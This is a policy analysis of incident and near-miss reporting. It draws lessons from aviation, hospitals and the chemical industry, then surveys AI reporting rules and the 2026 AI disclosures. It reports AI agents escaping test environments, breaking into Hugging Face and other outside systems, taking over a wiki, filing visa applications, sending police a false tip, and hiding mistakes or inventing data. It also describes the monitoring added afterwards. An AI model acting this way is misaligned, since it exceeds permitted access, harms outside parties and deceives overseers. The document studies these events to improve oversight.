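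New equipment explains part of the later decline. The team had identified crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, as at Dulles in 1974, as one of the main causes of death. By 2005 the FAA required American airliners to carry a device that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and warns the crew of a possible collision. Sharing deserves some credit for the device's effect, because shared analysis helped make the case for it. But the FAA had required a simpler ground alarm in the 1970s, long before the team existed, and might have required the new device without the shared analysis.

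The timing also limits how much near-miss reports can have contributed to the 83% fall. The industry's main programme for pooling flight data and safety reports from many airlines started only in 2007, after most of the fall had happened. The fall is therefore better evidence for jointly investigating accidents and installing the remedies than for exchanging near-miss reports.

### Hospitals

Hospitals adopted incident reporting in the early 2000s, partly following aviation's example. England's national system was soon receiving more than a million reports a year. In 2016 Carl Macrae, who later studied the Uber crash, argued that health services had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but neglected the investigation and follow-up that made the reports useful. Staff had too many reports to examine properly, and managers treated a rising number as an achievement in itself.

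Studies of outcomes mostly support this criticism. In a 2015 review of 43 studies, Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting often led hospitals to change a procedure, but found little evidence that patients were then harmed less. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues examined patients' records at ten hospitals in North Carolina from 2002 to 2007, a period of great interest in patient safety. Patients suffered about 25 harms per 100 admissions, and the rate did not fall significantly. Reporting may still have helped, because the rate might have risen without it.

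Incident reports cannot show whether sharing them reduces accidents, because they miss most of what goes wrong. In a 2011 comparison at three American hospitals, David Classen and colleagues found that voluntary reports captured about 1% of the harmful events that reviewers found by combining several methods. If staff began to report 2% of harmful events while the number of events fell by a quarter, the number of reports would still rise by half.

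Fieldwork suggests why hospitals gained so little. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied how nurses dealt with everyday failures and concluded, in a passage that Bennett and Snyder quote, that hospitals "are not learning from the daily problems" their workers face. A nurse who finds a supply cupboard empty can borrow from the next ward, which solves the problem for one patient but leaves nobody with a reason to fix the cause.

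### The chemical industry

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, which is often cited as a safety programme that failed, cut pollution more slowly than non-members. This is weak evidence about whether sharing reports reduces accidents, because the study measured emissions, and a company can release toxic waste for years without an accident. Information sharing was also only one part of Responsible Care, which consisted mainly of codes of practice.

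A later study measured accidents and reached the opposite conclusion. In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran compared nearly 3,000 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership made an accident about 69% less likely. Companies choose whether to join, so the researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which ones would. Their estimate is right only if that pressure did not affect accidents in any other way, and a company under scrutiny for its emissions might well have been more careful in general.

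Both findings could be true. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Members may have followed the programme's advice only where it served their interests.

A company can also fail to learn from incidents despite having procedures for doing so. According to Chemical Processing's *Workforce*, BP's refinery in Texas City had processes for investigating incidents and identifying improvements before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The federal board that investigates chemical accidents later found that the site had no "reporting and learning culture".

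### Near misses that encourage risk

A report of a near miss may make readers less careful if they focus on the fact that nobody was hurt rather than the fact that something went wrong. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found this effect in a series of experiments published in 2008.

In one experiment, NASA staff and other participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. They all read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded, escaped disaster by luck or failed, depending on the version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

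In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars with a storm approaching and had to decide whether to drive on or wait. Those who learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to drive. The instructions stated the chance of damage, so the earlier luck gave them no good reason to decide differently. They accepted the stated odds but felt safer. NASA's engineers may also have felt safer when shuttles kept returning intact despite damaged O-rings.

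How the report describes the near miss can reverse the effect. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Tinsley and Dillon gave people accounts of past hurricanes. Those who read only that a house had escaped damage were less inclined to protect themselves from the next storm, while those who also read that damage had come close, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car, were more inclined to.

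Accident records fit this pattern. In 2016 Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported that between 1990 and 2007, American airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that looked harmless. Together with the experiments, this suggests that simply sending out more reports of near misses could do nothing, or even make readers bolder.

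### Conditions for success

Two conditions have reasonable support. The first is that the reader can see what would have happened with worse luck. Randomised experiments and airline records both provide evidence for this, but the experiments tested individuals making hypothetical choices, so the size of the effect in a real organisation is unknown. The second is that an outside body turns the report into a recommendation or rule and presses organisations to act on it. The railway, airline and mining studies all suggest this, although none can fully separate outside pressure from other changes in the industry. They also do not show whether the body needs legal powers, or whether peer pressure and insurance premiums, as in nuclear power, would be enough.

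The evidence for two further conditions is more indirect. According to *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* (Schulze, Barlow and Angus), most research that finds organisations learn from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes are fairly clear. Investigators can usually establish why a rocket exploded, but they may not be able to establish why an AI agent made a mistake. Experience also seems to help organisations use what they learn. *Learning to learn from failures* (Desai, 2016) found strong support for this among railways, so a new company might gain less from the same report than an established one.

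Lessons also need renewing, but how to renew them is conjecture. The protection gained from the lessons of a fatal mining accident disappeared within about five years, and Madsen suspects this is because 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those present at an accident would still be at the mine five years later. A written report or a permanent rule could remain after they leave, but the study did not test either.

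Protecting people from blame has also not been proven to prevent accidents. Organisations almost certainly blame people too much. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5% of their organisations' failures deserved blame, but that their organisations treated 70 to 90% as blameworthy. Protection encourages people to report, as aviation shows, and there were fewer derailments in the railway trial, which included it. But hospitals also collected many reports, and for the most part their patients were no safer.

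## How AI incidents are reported today

As of December 2026, outsiders learn of AI incidents mainly from the press and from companies' own announcements. Six large developers also exchange some information privately, and a few governments require reports, mostly after serious harm. Nobody collects reports of AI accidents the way NASA collects reports from pilots. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries' preparations up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it could have missed confidential schemes.

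### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depends on people who submit news stories. Editors decide whether each story describes a new incident or adds to one they already have. They file all the coverage of one event under a single number to avoid counting a widely reported failure more than once.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does a similar job with software, which searches the world's news for articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard and groups those about the same event. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it makes mistakes about which ones describe an incident or hazard.

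The two methods give very different totals. According to Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for a British think tank, news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 incidents since 2014. The AI Incident Database held fewer than 1,000 at the time. Unreliable funding is another weakness. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* describes databases that relied on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations.

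In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, in effect a standard form for describing an incident. Using the form is voluntary, but anyone who does must complete seven of its 29 items. If a Canadian hospital regulator and a Brazilian bank regulator both used it, a researcher could combine their records. The records would still lack any facts that the people filling in the form didn't have.

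Missing facts are the main problem with any database built from news. Journalists rarely hear about near misses inside companies, and their first reports of an incident may not identify its cause. When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, no database editor could have listed it as an accident in an OpenAI test, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Trends are also hard to read. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if AI systems fail no more often.

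### What developers tell one another

The main private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

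The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats from people who try to steal models or tamper with them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its models or repairing its own systems. This restriction should ease the fear that a rival will use a report to improve its product, which is one reason companies don't report incidents.

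Most of the Forum's examples concern attackers. A member could describe an agent's escape from a test as a weakness or as evidence of autonomy, but none of the three categories clearly covers why staff let the test continue after seeing a warning. In this respect the agreement resembles the cyber-security centres that banks use to warn one another about malicious files.

Outsiders know little about how members use it. The Forum reports that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year, but it gives no figures or specific cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of its implementation and use were unclear.

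*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's public disclosure in July 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is some indirect evidence about the Forum's effectiveness, since any warnings its members had exchanged through it before then had evidently not led to the same discoveries, or at least not to public ones.

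The Forum wants to keep its exchange separate from official reporting. It argues that near misses belong mainly in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing obliges them to file a report with a regulator. Aviation supports the first point, since pilots report near misses voluntarily. But a compulsory system would bind the Forum's members, so they have a direct interest in the conclusion.

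In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working on safety with two other members, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could write a shared definition of a near miss, but it would need further powers to require anyone to report one.

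### What the law requires

The table compares the main legal duties as they stood in December 2026. Two of the five do not yet apply.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (applies now) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Companies track them under the Code but need not report each one | No duty to tell other developers |
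| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulators | No | Regulators inform the Commission |
| California, SB 53 (applies now) | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only some cases of deception | The office may inform other officials; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
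| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | Much as in California | Yearly reports by the state |
| China, generative AI measures (apply now) | Illegal content or illegal use | "Promptly" | The competent authorities | No | None specified |

In the European Union, the reporting duty that matters most to developers is in Article 55 of the AI Act. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching it.

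The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets reporting deadlines in days, which the Act does not. A company that has signed the Code should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cyber-security breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

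Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses appear three times in the Code but nowhere in the Act. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, reassessing their safety framework and updating the report on a model. The AI Office receives these model reports, so it may eventually learn of a near miss, but only if the company judges that the event changes its view of the risk.

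The Code also states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is much weaker than the immunity American pilots receive. It lets a company report without conceding fault, but it does not promise that regulators won't use what they read.

The second European duty, in Article 73, will cover AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 in most cases, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, a hospital whose diagnostic software fails may have duties under medical-device law, but no equivalent duty under the AI Act will be in force.

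California's SB 53 was the first American law to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. It also lets members of the public report to the state, so an engineer can report an incident without going through their employer. The threshold for a reportable incident is high. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can be reportable without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

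The Chinese measures were written to address illegal content. According to a July 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, providers who find such content or misuse must stop generating it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Separate rules require services that produce deepfakes to keep records and report harmful material. An agent that escaped from a test would not obviously fall under either set of rules. It might fall under China's general cyber-security rules, which since November 2025 have required network operators to report serious incidents, whatever their cause, within as little as one to four hours.

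All the deadlines counted in days or hours start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September. A company that detects an incident this late could meet a 15-day deadline and still report more than two months after the event. Short deadlines therefore do little unless companies also monitor their systems well, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives them no extra reason to look for incidents.

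The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists other laws that may happen to apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber-security incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. A company that sees alarming AI behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

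### Washington's steps in autumn 2026

The White House began asking AI developers for more disclosure in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed applications on a live government website. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) At its first formal meeting, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

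No general federal law backs this demand, so it is closer to political pressure than to a legal duty. It can still be useful, because developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. But "immediately" has no agreed meaning until somebody decides which events must be reported and to whom.

The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered a partial answer in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The last three cover reporting to affected parties, the government and the public.

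The document defines an "SI control incident" as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the event does not count as a control incident, because the hacker's commands are the primary cause. The definition therefore separates accidents from misuse, a distinction the European and Californian rules mostly do not make.

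A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall blocks the attempt. This is a near-miss, provided the agent broke no other limit on the way. A successful copy would be an incident, even if the agent then did nothing with it.

The agencies' descriptions of a control incident differ slightly. Under the joint document's definition, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", while the NSA's own announcement (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on the announcement might leave out a case where an agent broke into an internal system but caused no damage, although the joint definition includes it.

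Some of the practices directly address problems like OpenAI's. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, set criteria for the severity of incidents in advance, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. Hoefer adds that the document calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before work resumes. It also creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

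These practices include much of what the aviation and nuclear power industries already do, but a developer can ignore them without penalty. The division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, listed these responsibilities and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

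### Bills in Congress

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, is the mildest of the main proposals in Congress. FastDemocracy's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) dates its introduction to 18 June. The bill would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI failures and security flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. It would also create common definitions, but it would not require anyone to report.

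A week later Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, which would make reporting compulsory for developers of models that the Commerce Department designates. They would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

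Under the bill described in KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill* (2026), reportable events could include even unsuccessful attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. The bill would therefore cover some near misses. A company could file a first report in good faith and complete it later.

PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* proposes a penalty of up to $2 million per violation for failing to report, with each further day a separate offence. A company that hid an incident for 30 days could in principle owe $60 million. The bill would also protect reports from public disclosure, but the Commerce Department could still use them to enforce the law. This would reduce companies' fear of bad press more than their fear of the regulator.

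*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses most of California's definition but drops the requirement that somebody be hurt. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or "loss of control" would each count on its own. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

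None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Agreements between countries

National rules mostly send AI incident reports to national officials, though developers in other countries could also learn from them. On 28 October, at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting. He argued that the lessons of serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

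Less than two weeks later, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They all promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A warning shared only among signatories would not reach Google and Meta, two of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

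### The July incident under each rule

The Hugging Face break-in makes a good test of these rules, because OpenAI's staff had seen a clear early sign of trouble in May.

| Rule | Unauthorised internet access, May | Break-in at Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably below the threshold | Arguable; OpenAI notified the EU |
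| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident, if "significant" | Control incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Possibly, as an attempt to evade oversight | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Only if it counts as "loss of control" | Probably, as "loss of control" |

*Only the first two rules applied at the time. The classifications are readings of the texts, except where the table names officials or OpenAI.*

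Whether California's law required a report depends on its definitions. The break-in injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception was the only ground for reporting that left much room for argument, and it would have required evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of such a catastrophe.

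The European case is less clear. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm of some kind. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more explicit because it gives serious cyber-security breaches their own five-day deadline. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A commercial model was also involved, so the exemption might not have covered the whole event.

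OpenAI may have had no duty to notify the EU, even though it did. Hennis describes a separate report, which the Commission confirmed in September, about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. That event did not obviously meet the legal definition either. The company may have preferred to report too much because its conduct was under public scrutiny. A developer whose incident was still secret would have less reason to do so.

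The May event matters more for prevention, but probably neither rule in force required anyone to report it. If a law requires reports only after serious harm, those reports can help prevent similar accidents, but the warning signs before the first accident will usually go unreported.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research institute GovAI proposed changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public had learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reports. It recommends that lawmakers:

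1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours that reward early and frank reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

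The first two would have made the law cover OpenAI's May event. The fourth addresses the days in July when Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but OpenAI had not yet recognised its own agents. The third and seventh have the best support from other industries. Railways, for example, learned from one another's accidents mainly through investigators' recommendations and new regulations. GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons. Safe harbours bring in more reports, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is weaker.

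Compulsory reporting of near misses is the most disputed of the seven. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would bury the important signals, and the number of reports could be a problem. Suppose a developer's agents perform ten million tasks a month and one task in 10,000 includes a blocked attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions. The developer would have 1,000 possible near misses a month, most of them trivial. A regulator with 20 analysts could look at each one only briefly, and it would also receive reports from other developers.

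This is a stronger reason to set the threshold carefully than to leave near misses out. For example, a law could require reports only when an agent had passed at least one layer of protection, and let companies summarise the rest as monthly totals. OpenAI's May event would require a report, while a blocked request to open a file would not. But any threshold gives a company a reason to classify doubtful events as trivial, so someone outside the company would have to check a sample of them.

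### Open models and smaller deployers

Most of these rules and proposals focus on a few large developers. California and New York determine which models to cover largely by the computing power used to train them. Responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang, who study the social effects of technology, argue that this criterion misses much of the danger from AI agents. An agent's risk also depends on how independently it acts, which tools it can use and where people use it.

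Open-weight models are the clearest gap in incident reporting, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what happens. If a small clinic connected a downloaded model to its appointment system and the model deleted a month of bookings, the clinic would have the logs, but neither state law would require it to report the incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole chain, from the developer through the companies that adapt a model to the organisation that uses it.

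By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded ones were designed for environments without constraints. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The worm is evidence about deliberate misuse, not accidents, but it does show that a model anyone can run at home may be capable enough to do serious damage.

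The arguments against wider reporting duties are mostly practical. A clinic has no safety team, cannot inspect how the model was trained and may not know whether the model, the software around it or the clinic's instructions caused the failure. Thousands of poor reports could distract analysts from a few important ones. Computing power is also easy to measure, whereas a company and a regulator could argue for months about how "autonomous" an agent is.

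The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk systems divide responsibility for incidents between deployers and providers. Once the rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the system's provider and the authorities, and the provider will have to investigate. The first report will therefore come from whoever is most likely to notice the failure. This division works less well when a deployer builds its own system from an open model, because the deployer may then also be the provider.

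For smaller organisations, Matias and Zhang recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting common standards for what a report should contain. They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. An investigator therefore cannot rely on the clinic's model to explain why it deleted the bookings. The clinic would need to have been recording the model's instructions and actions before anything went wrong. A voluntary database such as the one in H.R. 9333 could encourage this record-keeping but not require it.

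## What the AI disclosures of 2026 show about sharing

After the Hugging Face break-in, several AI developers published accounts of their own models' accidents, mostly without a clear legal duty to do so. These companies compete for the same customers, so the second half of 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of whether rivals learn from one another's incident reports. Nobody can know what the others would have done if OpenAI had kept quiet, but the published dates show fairly well who searched their records, why, and how long each step took.

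### One report leads to another

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

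Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the second day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

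Anthropic found these incidents almost as soon as it looked, although some had gone unnoticed for three months or more. They were evidently not very hard to find, but the company had no particular reason to search until OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. A cyber-security centre would have circulated a list of the flaws used against Hugging Face, but that list would not have led Anthropic to its own problem. The useful part of OpenAI's announcement was the general fact that models had got out of a supposedly closed test.

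A much wider search by Anthropic later raised the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The evidence about Meta is weaker. Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks of the break-in, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) attributes to a test environment that somebody had accidentally left open. The group does not say why Meta looked for these incidents, so only the timing links Meta's disclosure to OpenAI's report.

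The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this failure differed from those in the earlier cases.

### What Anthropic changed

A month after its first report, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and added a program that watches for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments. Anthropic says it learned from OpenAI's disclosure that the test environment itself needed strengthening,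 even though no Claude model had needed to break out of one.

The company also asked outside testers to follow a set of practices and explained the failures behind them. One practice is to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July cases, Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, and the models mistook the real systems they found for part of a simulation. A tester who knows this can see why the wording matters and apply the same idea to other instructions.

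OpenAI's published details were also useful for research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on details of the Hugging Face break-in and the British case. The model tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved less. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details, since it could not have built the simulations from a short notice that an incident had occurred.

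But the lessons did not spread to every kind of test. In August, while Anthropic was making these changes, one of its models filed 19 visa applications on a live US government website. It had already filed one in May, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Hoefer says the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, and looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. Anthropic had been searching for models that escaped from closed tests, but this model had too much freedom in an ordinary test. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

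Anthropic also revised its explanation of the first incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, and listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents. By the end of August it had added two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. A report written within a week can warn other companies where to look, but its account of the causes may need revision. A company comparing itself with a rival also has a motive to choose the milder explanation first.

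### Time to detect and time to disclose

| Event | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public websites | October 2025 and January | By mid-September | 16 September |
| Anthropic models enter outside organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | May | Late May | August |
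| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | 9 October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Between 7 and 13 July | 19–21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October |

*All dates are in 2026 unless stated. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.*

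The false tip is the easiest case to divide into stages. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model filled in a form offering information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and the police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

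That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, Anthropic took 65 to 74 days to notice it and another 7 to 16 to tell the police. The city's police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of that time.

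In OpenAI's May incident, by contrast, staff noticed almost at once that agents were reaching the internet, but the public did not learn of it for about three months. An earlier report might have warned other developers sooner, but better monitoring would not have. If OpenAI had published its observation at the start of June, and Anthropic had reacted as fast as it did in July, Anthropic could have found its April incident about seven weeks earlier. It might also have prevented any of the others that had not yet happened.

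Slow detection harms the developer too. If somebody had noticed the first visa application in May, Anthropic could have changed the test before its model filed 19 more.

The longest gap in the table is about 11 months, and it is unclear how much of it passed before OpenAI noticed the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest of the six cases to October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI noticed the October case only in March or later, in which case detection took at least four and a half months. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used "six months" loosely.

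Outsiders sometimes disclose an incident before the company does. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been dormant for years. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo recounts that two anonymous sources had told Reuters the company learned of the posts weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. If the sources are right, OpenAI was withholding information about one incident around the time it published a long technical report on another.

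### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI promised a disclosure procedure when it acknowledged the wiki posts, and published it on 16 September along with the six further cases. All six concerned unreleased models or training runs, and the models' behaviour included hiding mistakes, inventing data and passing messages between runs that should have been separate. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's reason for publishing, which was that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

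Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. As Fried and Sabin describe the procedure, each case goes onto one of three tracks:

- Cases that are "ready for disclosure" should become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a "minor investigation" should become public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a "larger investigation" take longer, with no fixed target. This track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations.

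OpenAI promises to lean towards publishing when it is unsure how much a case matters. An employee who thinks a case should be public, but is overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

This is more specific than anything the company had before, and it covers events that official rules mostly miss, such as the wiki posts. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice also go to officials rather than the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

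OpenAI still decides whether a case counts, which track it belongs on, and whether legal or security obligations justify withholding details. The track for cases involving other organisations has the loosest deadline, though these cases are often the most serious. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have gone on that track. OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes investigating such a case, as it did in July, but it has not promised to.

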